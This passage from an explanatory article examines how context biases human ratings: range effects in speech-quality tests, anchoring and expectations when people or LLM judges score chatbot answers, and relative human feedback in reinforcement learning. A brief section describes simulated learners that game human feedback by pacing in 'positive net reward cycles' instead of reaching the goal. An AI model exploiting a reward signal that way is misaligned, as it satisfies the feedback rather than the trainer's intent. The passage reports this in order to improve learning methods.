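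But the listeners didn't stretch their scores across the whole scale. Even in the smallest test they chose high scores more often than low ones, although they heard none of the poor systems in that experiment. Cooper and Yamagishi take this skew as a sign that people keep some sense of absolute quality while they adjust to the range. The score of 2.84 for the worst synthetic voice in the test supports this interpretation, because the voice would have scored much closer to 1 if the listeners had judged it only against what they heard in that session.

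### How much of the fall is due to the range

Cooper and Yamagishi acknowledge that choosing the top systems by noisy scores is a weakness in the design. Some systems will have reached the top partly by luck, so their scores would tend to fall in any second test. But this effect should be small. If ratings of one system have a standard deviation of about a point, an average of 304 of them will typically be off by about 0.06 points. Chance would have raised the score of even the luckiest of 187 systems by only about 0.2 points, far less than 1.28.

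The change of listeners is a more serious problem. The baseline listeners were native speakers of Japanese and the new ones were native speakers of English, and nobody repeated the full test of 187 systems with English speakers. Native speakers may notice misplaced stress or odd intonation that foreign listeners miss. That would lower the scores of flawed voices but not natural ones and reveal more differences between systems, and a narrower range should have the same effects.

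The 2021 study mentions strong correlations between Japanese and English listeners' scores, but its own results show that scores can shift a lot while correlations stay high. In machine translation, the choice of raters can also make a large difference. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared two groups who marked errors in translations under almost the same procedure. The group that had met stricter requirements spent 2.46 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for the other group, and found about five times as many errors.

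The sizes of the largest falls don't help much either. The worst remaining system starts from a higher score each time the test narrows, and so has further to drop. If the range were the only influence, the falls should have grown, but they barely did. Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that a system may lose up to about a point in a narrower test, however narrow it is. A change of listeners would explain the similar sizes of the falls at least as well.

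It's also hard to conclude much from the finding that scores fell most for systems near the bottom of each new test. The top 11 had started with similar scores, so whichever of them came last was bound to show a large drop.

Comparing only the new tests is cleaner, because English speakers took all of them. The system that lost 1.28 points in the 11-system test lost 0.89 in the 23-system test. So reducing the number of systems from 23 to 11 lowered its score by another 0.39 points, with the same number of ratings and the same kind of listener. This figure is rough, because it concerns one extreme system and the tests had only 24 and 48 listeners, but it is better evidence of a range effect than the full 1.28.

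The rise in significant differences is harder to interpret because the number of ratings per system tripled between the test of 93 systems and the test of 23, and more ratings make small differences easier to detect. The number of significant differences then stayed at 25 between the tests of 23 and 11 systems, which had the same number of ratings per system. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that listeners had by then found every difference they could hear.

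The early jump from 2 to 11 coincides with the change from Japanese to English speakers. It can't be due to more ratings, because the test of 93 systems had fewer ratings than the baseline. The statistical threshold may also have changed. The researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. If they based it on all the pairs in a test, the threshold was set for 17,391 pairs in the baseline but only 55 in the smallest test.

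### Old voices beside new ones

Adding better systems should have much the same effect as removing worse ones, because both leave the older systems nearer the bottom of the range. Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, tried this with the 2013 edition of the Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition. They took the best representative of each older technology, added four modern systems and had listeners rate them all for naturalness. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, their order stayed the same, but a difference between two of them was no longer significant. Adding the better systems seems to have brought the older systems' scores closer together.

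Nine years had also passed, and people had got used to better synthetic voices. A United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, the International Telecommunication Union, lists the possible reasons for such a change in a recommendation called ITU-T P.1401. Mittag, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-Aware Loss for Training Image and Speech Quality Prediction Models*, summarise them:

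- Rating noise: the same listener may score the same sample differently on another occasion, even if the samples come in the same order.
- Order effect: ratings show contrast with the samples heard just before.
- Corpus effect: scores depend on the average quality of the samples in the test, on how that quality is spread, and on how often each kind of distortion comes up.
- Long-term effects: people's expectations change as they get used to better technology, and languages and cultures differ in what they understand by a word such as "good".

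Random ordering can even out the order effect but can't remove the corpus effect, because every order contains the same samples. Mittag and colleagues describe the corpus effect as the largest of the four influences. In one of their examples, clean speech with the limited sound of an old telephone line scores higher when all the other samples have that sound too than when some have the fuller sound of a modern call. The effect also covers familiarity, since people mark down a distortion more heavily if they seldom hear it during the test.

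The corpus effect can shift all the scores in a test by about the same amount, as when a test of mostly poor samples leads people to rate everything generously. It can also change the slope, so that the same loss of quality lowers the score by more points in one test than in another. The slope tends to change when a test covers only part of the range of quality. Mittag and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ratings of image quality, and they warn that a model trained on several datasets may learn from scores that put samples in the wrong order.

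The older systems' one-point drop in 2022 could come from the corpus effect, from long-term effects or from both. Later work by the same researchers supports a role for the corpus effect. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the research centre where two of them work, describes four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 competition. The presence of worse systems affected the scores, and so did the presence of better ones. A general rise in expectations wouldn't make a voice's score depend on which other voices were in the test.

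### When scores stay put

Scores are quite stable if the test stays the same. *MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues) repeated a set of Google's listening tests within about a year, using the same samples, questions and scale. Each test included samples from only one system. The average change was 0.015 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and a typical test moved up or down by 0.07.

In the same tests, scores from the original and repeated rounds had a correlation of 0.956, so the differences between systems were reproducible. This also suggests that listeners bring a standard with them. If they judged each sample only against the others in the session, a good system and a bad one heard separately would get similar averages, which would differ only because some systems had more samples near the top of their own range. Some of the consistency may come from the mixture of languages,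 since people who speak different languages may use the scale differently.

Published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser from Google, look much less steady. It scored 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi write that its naturalness "appears to have gotten worse over the years". They suggest that researchers may be unintentionally narrowing the range of quality in their tests, as each new study compares Tacotron 2 with better systems.

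They add that the three scores can't be compared directly. The listeners, sentences, training data and settings all differed, as did the component that turns the system's output into sound, and even the steps on the rating scale. A weaker version of Tacotron 2 would also have scored lower, even if the other systems in the test had no effect on its ratings. The three scores are consistent with a shifting standard, but also with several other explanations.

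Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, tell reviewers that scores from separate listening tests can't be meaningfully compared. Researchers who want to show that they have beaten an existing system should include it in their own test instead of quoting its published score. Cooper and colleagues also note that a popular alternative, in which listeners rate several versions of a sentence side by side, gives relative scores too.

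Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that synthetic speech has become so good that scores crowd together near the top of the scale and hide the differences between strong systems. Range-equalizing bias might be expected to prevent this, since listeners would use the whole scale however good the voices were. But the bias and the crowding can both occur if listeners stretch the scale only part of the way. A test that includes some poor voices will leave the excellent ones crowded at the top, and so may a test of excellent voices alone, if listeners remember what a bad one sounds like.

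### Whether people change their opinion or only their scores

None of these speech studies shows whether a voice that lost a point sounded worse to listeners or whether listeners only used the scale more strictly. The older systems kept the same order, which is consistent with either explanation.

The order did change among Cooper and Yamagishi's top 11 systems. Their rank correlation with the baseline fell from 0.83 in the test of 93 systems to 0.31 in the test of 11. But the systems that swapped places hadn't differed significantly in the baseline, and the two pairs that did differ significantly kept their order, so this doesn't show a change of opinion either.

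Mellers and Birnbaum had people rate the darkness of dot patterns. Everyone rated the same six patterns, which had 12 to 90 dots, and five extras. The extras were sparse for some people, with 14 to 23 dots, and dense for others, with 47 to 77. They changed the ratings of the six shared patterns much as range-frequency theory predicts. Sparse extras ranked between the sparser shared patterns, which pushed those patterns' ratings apart. Dense extras did the same to the denser patterns. The effect was large even when people could use any whole number from 1 to 100, so a finer scale doesn't remove it.

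In a second experiment, people looked at the patterns in pairs and judged how much they differed in darkness. Patterns whose ratings had moved apart did not seem further apart when compared directly. They should have if the extras had changed how dark the patterns looked. It seems that each pattern looked equally dark in both contexts and that people changed only how they used the scale.

The result was different in a third experiment, in which people judged the difference between the darkness of a dot pattern and the size of a circle. Changing the range and spacing of the dot patterns altered the comparisons in a way that the use of the scale couldn't explain. Darkness and size have no common unit, so people may have judged each pattern relative to other patterns and each circle relative to other circles.

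Memory research also provides evidence that the impression itself can change. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* reports that the value people recall for an item depends on how closely other items' values cluster around its own. Stricter use of a rating scale can't fully explain this effect, because people were recalling calories.

People who judge chatbot answers make both kinds of comparison. Deciding which of two answers contains more errors resembles comparing two dot patterns, so the range of quality in the batch may not affect that choice. Weighing thoroughness against brevity is more like comparing darkness with size, so the rest of the batch might change which answer a rater actually prefers. However, findings about dots and circles may not apply to chatbot answers, and a direct test would need raters to choose between the same two answers after seeing different batches.

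Speech researchers could quite easily run the equivalent test by having some listeners rate a wide range of voices and others a narrow range, then asking both groups to compare the same pairs. Cooper and Yamagishi proposed pairwise comparisons of the top systems for a different purpose, which was to check whether listeners had already found all the audible differences.

### Rankings in machine translation

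A related problem arises at WMT, an annual conference where teams enter machine translation systems in a shared competition. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, ran simulations based on real ratings and found that one very good or very bad system could change how the others ranked. The simulations added or removed scores without collecting new ratings, so the change must come from how the organisers process the scores and is not evidence of range-equalizing bias in the raters.

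Rescaling scores can reverse the order of two systems if they are rated alongside systems of different quality. Suppose the organisers correct for harsh and generous raters by subtracting each rater's average from their scores. One rater gives system A a 70 and a terrible system, C, a 10. Another rater with the same standards gives A's rival, B, a 75 and a decent system, D, a 65. After the adjustment, A has +30 and B has +5, so A ranks above B even though B originally scored higher.

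So correcting for differences between raters can create a range effect that was not in anyone's judgement. Leaving the scores uncorrected is also a problem, because raters do differ. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) found that people varied widely in how they applied a scale, even after instruction and training, and measured this variation by having everyone rate one fixed set of translations.

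Ratings can depend on the material a rater happens to receive as well as on the systems. Knowles also examined whether rankings depend on how hard the documents are to translate. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) discusses context in another sense, the neighbouring sentences in the same document, which evaluators increasingly show to raters. A rater who sees the previous sentence may notice that a translation that looked fine by itself uses the wrong pronoun, and would be right to lower its score. Showing every output in isolation would remove this useful effect of context along with the unwanted influence of the batch.

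## Anchors and expectations formed before rating begins

A rater can have a reference point before reading any outputs. The rating form may display a colleague's score, the instructions may include an example of a good answer, or the rater may know that an expensive new system wrote the text. Randomizing the order of outputs for each rater doesn't remove these influences, because they don't depend on the order or on which outputs are in the batch.

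### Anchoring and its rival explanations

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to end up too close to a value they considered beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

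Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust it too little. The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. One group of students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group estimated the same product written in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest.

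Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens, and *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* lists five possible explanations. Three of them have different consequences for ratings. Suppose a rater is about to score the answer about the wine stain and can see that an earlier reviewer gave it a 2 out of 5.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes one explanation, a refined version of insufficient adjustment in which people start at the anchor and consider values further and further from it until they reach one that seems plausible. For example, a rater who would accept any score from 3 to 4 stops at 3 if the earlier reviewer gave a 2, but at 4 if the reviewer gave a 5.

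Mussweiler and Strack instead proposed selective recall, which they called selective accessibility. A rater who considers whether the answer deserves a 2 thinks of reasons why it might. The rater notices the missing advice about the hidden patch and thinks less about what the answer gets right.

The third explanation, from Frederick and Mochon, is that the anchor distorts the response scale. After the rater has thought about a 2, a 4 seems very high, so the rater writes a 3 instead, even though their opinion hasn't changed.

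Selective recall changes the rater's opinion of the answer, so it could also change a direct choice between this answer and another. Scale distortion changes only the score the rater gives. As evidence for scale distortion, Frederick and Mochon found that considering a number affected later answers on the same scale but not related judgements on other scales. Under insufficient adjustment, a range of scores seems acceptable to the rater rather than a single score, and the anchor determines which end of the range they choose.

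*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports evidence against Frederick and Mochon's account. Participants considered an anchor for an object, then answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale before estimating the object's value. If anchors worked by distorting the scale, those twelve values should have distorted it again. But the original anchor still affected the estimate, and the last number people considered before estimating had little effect. This fits Kramer and Pustelnik's finding that selecting an arbitrary number barely changed the rating of the next face. A number seems to matter more when people have compared it with the thing they are judging. Seeing an earlier reviewer's score for the same answer encourages raters to make that comparison.

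### A reference answer worth 100 points

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) ran the most direct test of anchoring in ratings of chatbot output, in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. They trained three chatbots on Reddit conversations, and 77 crowdworkers rated 50 sets of replies for readability and coherence (whether the reply suited the conversation). The workers could use any number, a method called magnitude estimation. About half of them also saw the reply a Reddit user had written, with a score of 100 beside it.

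Workers who saw this reference gave higher scores. When the two questions appeared on one screen, these workers gave an average score of 72.9, compared with 58.9 from workers who didn't see it. The difference was about 18 points for readability and 10 for coherence. When the questions appeared on separate screens, the averages were 69.0 with the reference and 61.3 without it.

If the workers had used the human reply mainly as a standard of quality, a good one should have made the chatbots' replies look worse. Instead the scores went up, which looks like assimilation to the number 100. But Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number from that of the text. Reddit replies can be poor, and a worker who is told that a careless remark is worth 100 may reasonably conclude that a slightly worse one is worth 80. And on a scale with no fixed end, people without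 a reference have to invent their own unit, so a higher average needn't mean that workers thought the replies were better.

Raters also agreed more in three of the four comparisons. Santhanam and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 as disagreements about the same reply shrink relative to the differences between replies. With both questions on one screen, it rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence. On separate screens, it rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for readability. Each group had only 18 to 22 workers, so a few unusual raters could have affected these figures.

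### Agreement without accuracy

Developers often treat agreement as evidence that ratings are good, but an anchor can increase it without making anyone more accurate. A simple model of anchoring makes this easier to see:

score = (1 − k) × own judgement + k × anchor

where k is the strength of the anchor, between 0 and 1. Suppose that the answers vary in quality, that each rater's own judgement is the true quality plus a random error, and that errors vary as much as quality does. Now show every rater the same anchor for each answer, chosen at random with the same spread as quality. With k = 0.5, the model gives these correlations:

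| | No anchor | Random anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Between two raters' scores | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Between one rater's scores and true quality | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Between the average of very many raters and true quality | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The anchor halves each rater's personal error, so the raters agree more. It also halves the influence of true quality and replaces the lost half with a random number shared by all the raters. Averaging removes personal errors but not the anchor, so hiring more raters helps much less than it would without the anchor.

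If the anchor is accurate, such as an average score from many careful reviews, moving towards it will usually improve a noisy rater's score. Agreement between raters would rise whether the anchor was accurate or not, so it can't be used to judge the anchor's accuracy.

The model also gives some reason to doubt that anchoring alone raised agreement in the chatbot experiment, where every reference reply had a score of 100. If people had merely moved all their scores part of the way towards 100, the differences between replies would have shrunk along with the disagreements, and the agreement measure would have stayed about the same. Something else probably helped, such as having a common unit or an example of a coherent reply. The ratings may really have improved, but the experiment had no independent measure of quality to check them against.

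Berzak, Huang and colleagues did check quality in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). Five trained students marked the grammar of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch and a second reviewed them. Two more students each reviewed labels from a different parser, a program that identifies the grammatical role of each word. Reviewers didn't know where the labels came from and could change any they disagreed with.

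Both parsers were about 82% accurate on the strictest measure when judged against labels that started from a human's annotation. Accuracy rose to 89% for one parser and 88% for the other when each was judged against students' corrections of its own output. Each parser also scored higher, at 84% to 85%, against corrections of the other's output, because the two shared some tendencies that the students left uncorrected.

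The remaining student then compared the finished versions wherever they differed, again without knowing their sources. These judges preferred the labels that had started with a human in 57% to 64% of cases. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the parsers had produced. So starting from a parser's output raised agreement with that parser and lowered the quality of the labels.

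The human-based labels were also anchored, since their reviewers started with someone else's work and left about 95% of it unchanged. The experiment therefore compares a good starting point with a worse one. A developer who asks people to correct an AI judge's scores can likewise expect the corrected scores to make that judge look more accurate than it is.

People may also be too confident in scores that share an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people trust predictions more when the evidence behind them is consistent, even if the pieces of evidence agree only because they overlap. If five raters have all seen the same suggested score, their agreement may partly reflect that score, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among five raters who scored independently.

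### Suggested labels and lists of errors

A suggestion can also influence ratings by saving raters work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures themselves but presented them as "according to the AI". Some people only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one.

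People who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68% compared with 66%). This differs from the usual anchoring because someone may accept a figure they doubt to avoid having to find a better one. A person who rates chatbot responses and has to justify every score below 4 in writing has a similar incentive to give a 4.

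Whether people caught a wrong suggestion seemed to depend heavily on how easy it was to check. They caught 82% of wrong figures that contained a simple slip, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules. We can't tell whether trust in the AI caused the lower rate, because everyone in the experiment saw suggestions and we don't know how many of them would have got the hard tables right unaided.

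Beck and colleagues also tried to create an expectation by making the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven suggestions. Attitudes from before the experiment were better predictors. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Because attitudes can't be randomly assigned, some other difference between enthusiasts and sceptics might explain this.

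Rating forms often include a list of things to check, and the list may affect what people value. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate model outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group first checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes, and then gave an overall score. In almost every case, the second group's overall scores correlated more strongly with the errors. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning that looking for particular errors made those errors count for more in the overall judgement.

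The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the second group marked errors. Someone who dislikes an answer may both mark it as inaccurate and give it a low score, which would raise the correlation for that group even if the checklist had no influence. The same study has signs of this, since people marked more factual errors in outputs that belonged to a different prompt, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A stronger test would compare both groups' overall scores with errors marked by a third group.

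Average scores barely moved, changing by at most 0.13 points for any of the five sources of text. The human-written references fell from third place to last, but the gaps were so small that this could easily be chance. A checklist may therefore change which answers score well without making raters noticeably stricter overall. It seems to affect the rater's opinion by drawing attention to some features at the expense of others, whereas a displayed score suggests a level of quality. A checklist could therefore influence pairwise comparisons as well.

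Language models also respond to anchors when they act as judges. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying the text was a revision and giving a random number below 4 as its earlier score. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when the note was present, by 0.03 to 0.71 points. The note also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not have caused all of the drop. People's estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment depended on the size of the anchor, but a closer look at GPT-4.1 gave mixed results. The size of the earlier score made almost no difference for one text, while for another each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. Telling the model to ignore the note didn't reduce the overall drop. These are older models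 and the effects varied widely between them, so a developer would need to test each judge separately. Developers can also delete the earlier score from the prompt, a remedy that is harder to apply to people.

### What people expect from an AI

An anchor usually comes with a particular output, whereas an expectation is about the system that produced it. People can form an expectation from an advertisement, a model's name or a single sentence of description.

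Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people a chatbot to help them plan a holiday. Customer-support workers secretly wrote the chatbot's replies, using a fixed database of flights and hotels. Before the conversation, some participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that the model was a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive. The support workers didn't know which description a participant had read. In the first study, 140 people rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5:

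| Description | Usability expected | Usability after the conversation | Willingness to keep using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low competence | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 |
| High competence | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 |

The description that raised expectations by 0.69 points lowered the later usability rating by 0.44, which is a contrast effect. Even the people with high expectations found the chatbot easier to use than they had predicted, so the effect did not depend on disappointment. They were just less pleasantly surprised, which is enough to lower a rating under reference dependence.

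The descriptions may also have changed the conversations. Someone who expects a toddler might ask short, simple questions and so get better answers, and part of the difference in ratings would then reflect those better answers. This could have happened even though the support workers didn't know the description, because they were replying to whatever people wrote.

In a later study, Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more interested in trying a chatbot whose description suggested competence. A company that advertises its chatbot as highly competent might therefore attract more users but receive lower ratings from them.

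Other experiments have found assimilation. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a sham AI that was said to analyse a person's webcam image and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. In an experiment where each person worked both with and without it, people rated their own performance higher when they thought it was helping, but their error rate didn't change significantly. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) reports that people expected a sham AI to help them even after reading a negative description of it, and still thought it effective after using it.

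These participants were judging how well they had done with the AI rather than scoring its outputs. Khadpe and colleagues cite a closer case, in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a positive review of it and lower after reading a negative one.

### When expectations produce contrast

The placebo experiments and the holiday chatbot differ in how easily people could check what they had heard. Nobody can tell from a word puzzle whether software chose it after studying their face, so people had little else to go on besides the description. But they could easily see that a holiday planner that found three suitable hotels was more capable than a toddler. Expectations probably fill in what people can't see for themselves, which produces assimilation. When the difference is obvious, people probably use the expectation as a standard of comparison, which produces contrast.

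This fits Sherif and his colleagues' hypothesis about near and remote anchors, because a large gap is easier to notice. It also fits Bless and Schwarz's model, if an expectation enters a person's picture of the system only when nothing plainly contradicts it.

In the holiday experiment, Khadpe and colleagues predicted that warmth ratings might show either assimilation or contrast. They concluded that warmth showed assimilation, partly because people were more willing to cooperate with a chatbot they expected to be warm. The support workers were told to write neutral replies, so participants saw little evidence of warmth or coldness, and their expectations should have had room to influence the ratings. But the warmth ratings afterwards averaged 3.64 for the warm descriptions and 3.50 for the cold ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is stronger evidence against a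 large contrast effect than it is for assimilation.

The effect of a famous name on ratings of chatbot answers would then depend on the question. If a celebrated new model gets a simple sum wrong, the mistake may seem worse to a rater who knows the model's name than the same mistake from an obscure model. On a question about inheritance law, a rater who is not a lawyer may score the famous model's answer higher than it deserves. Nobody seems to have varied both reputation and ease of checking in an experiment on language-model answers, so this remains a prediction. Hiding the names would help in both cases, though a rater may recognise a model by its style.

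### Complaints about deployed models

Users of a deployed chatbot form expectations over months, and they often complain when it seems to get worse. A one-point drop in satisfaction could mean that the quality of the answers fell by one point or that users' reference point rose by one point, and complaints alone don't show which.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, which many people had grown used to. Some of them protested, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. These users may have been judging GPT-5 against a familiar model instead of on its merits, and loss aversion might have added to this if they gave more weight to what they missed than to what had improved. But a person with a fixed standard could also have preferred GPT-4o's manner. Some users may also have been reacting to a technical fault. OpenAI's chief executive,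 Sam Altman, said that the system for switching automatically between models had broken down on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was.

Around the same time, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had deteriorated. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had reduced the quality of some answers during August and early September. The company said it had at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Before that report, nobody had announced a change that would explain the complaints, and rising expectations were a plausible cause, since someone who has had months of good answers may stop being impressed by them.

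Neither episode rules out the influence of expectations. Some people who complained about Claude may never have received a faulty answer, and some who missed GPT-4o may have come to like its successor once they got used to it. To find out how much the reference point had moved, a company would need to measure the quality of the answers independently of those users' satisfaction.

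## Feedback given relative to a model's earlier behaviour

When users complain about a deployed chatbot, its quality and their reference point may both have changed. An experimenter can hold quality constant by showing people different earlier behaviour and then having them all judge the same later behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did this with a simulated dog.

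### The virtual dog

Online workers had to teach the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step they gave feedback with a slider that ran from −50 to 50, where zero meant "Do Nothing". The labels on one side included scolding and a mild electric shock, and those on the other included praise and treats.

The dog made three trips from the same starting point. The researchers had programmed all its movements in advance, so it wasn't really learning. In one group it behaved badly on the first two trips, walking straight through the green squares. In another it behaved acceptably on those trips, taking a detour that avoided the green squares but took longer than necessary. In the last group it behaved well and took the shortest permitted route. On the third trip the dog took the detour in every group, so at the first step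 of that trip the groups differed only in the dog's earlier behaviour.

| First two trips | Mean feedback on the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People rated the step significantly higher after bad behaviour than after acceptable or good behaviour. The gaps of 28 and 21 points would be about 1.1 and 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The acceptable and good groups did not differ significantly.

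Feedback in each group also differed significantly from zero, but the evidence that people rewarded the formerly bad dog is fairly weak. It comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The mean in that group is far below the median, so some people must have punished the step quite severely even though it was an improvement.

Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because they get tired. But tiredness is a poor explanation for a difference between reward and punishment among people who had all watched two trips.

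However, the researchers also told participants at the start that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three behaviours. The label alone could have set an expectation, as the descriptions of the holiday chatbot did. The experiment can't separate the effect of what people had read about the dog from the effect of what they had seen it do.

The acceptable group is also hard to interpret, because its members watched the same mediocre route three times. Anyone who punished the detour on the first two trips saw the dog ignore the punishment, and may have punished it harder on the third. Or people in this group may have compared the detour with the best route instead of with the dog's earlier trips.

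Participants in every group may even have thought equally well of the detour, and those who had seen bad behaviour may have praised it because praise seemed likely to help. The number they gave would then be meant to teach rather than to report their opinion. People do sometimes seem to use feedback this way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system.

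### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage function, is a good model of such feedback:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's situation and a is the action it takes. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the learner takes that action and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total reward expected if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is the difference between the two, so it measures how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* as the relative gain over the average action in that situation.

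V(s) acts as the reference point, and it rises as the learner improves. As an invented example, suppose the dog chooses one of three routes on each trip. The route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the dog takes each route.

| Stage | Green / detour / shortest | V | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest route |
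|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% / 10% / 0% | 0.6 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
| Middle | 10% / 80% / 10% | 5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| Late | 0% / 10% / 90% | 9.6 | −3.6 | +0.4 |
| Habit | 0% / 0% / 100% | 10 | −4 | 0 |

A trainer who followed this formula would praise the detour early and punish it later, even though it is always worth 6. The trainer would praise the shortest route less as the dog took it more often, and would stop praising it once it became a habit.

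Such a trainer's average score would also be useless for measuring progress. At the late stage, for example, the dog gets −3.6 on a tenth of its trips and +0.4 on the rest, which averages zero. The average is zero at every other stage too, even though the dog goes from mostly bad to perfect.

The formula correctly predicts that people will reward the detour if the dog previously behaved worse and punish it if the dog previously behaved better. But for a dog that has always taken the detour, it predicts feedback of about zero, whereas people gave −18.3.

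### What goes wrong when a learner treats feedback as a fixed reward

An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose a trainer gives a dog +5 for each step towards home and −2 for each step away. The dog can gain 3 points per lap by pacing back and forth, without ever reaching home. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which simulated learners often found such "positive net reward cycles" in people's feedback.

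Chuang and colleagues had people teach simulated dogs to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. Each dog started beside the door, so the teacher first had to coax it away. A perfect teacher who knew how the dog learned would need 11 steps on average, however much weight the dog gave to future rewards. Human teachers did best with dogs that gave little weight to future rewards and changed a lot after each piece of feedback. This fits the idea that people use feedback to comment on the latest action rather than to give the learner rewards to accumulate.

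TAMER, an earlier method for learning from human feedback, avoids the pacing problem. It predicts the feedback each action would get and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up future rewards. But it still treats each piece of feedback as a measurement of a fixed quantity.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed the consequence with a small wheeled robot that was meant to stay still whenever a ball was present and move forward when only a cylinder was present. They first taught it to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together into a large signal. Then they taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for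 staying still below its estimate for moving forward.

Advantage feedback would cause a similar problem even if the trainer followed the formula perfectly. Suppose a learner averages the feedback from equal numbers of trips at the early and late stages in the table above. The detour scored +5.4 early and −3.6 late, which averages +0.9. The dog never took the shortest route at the early stage, so that route's only score is the late one, +0.4, and the learner would pick the detour instead.

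### How COACH uses relative feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an alternative called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each piece of feedback, it changes the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α for the size of the adjustment and f for the feedback. The probability that the policy takes action a in situation s is π(s, a), and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Dividing by the probability compensates for common actions getting feedback more often.

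Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. A weak reward for staying still strengthens that behaviour, so the robot doesn't unlearn it.

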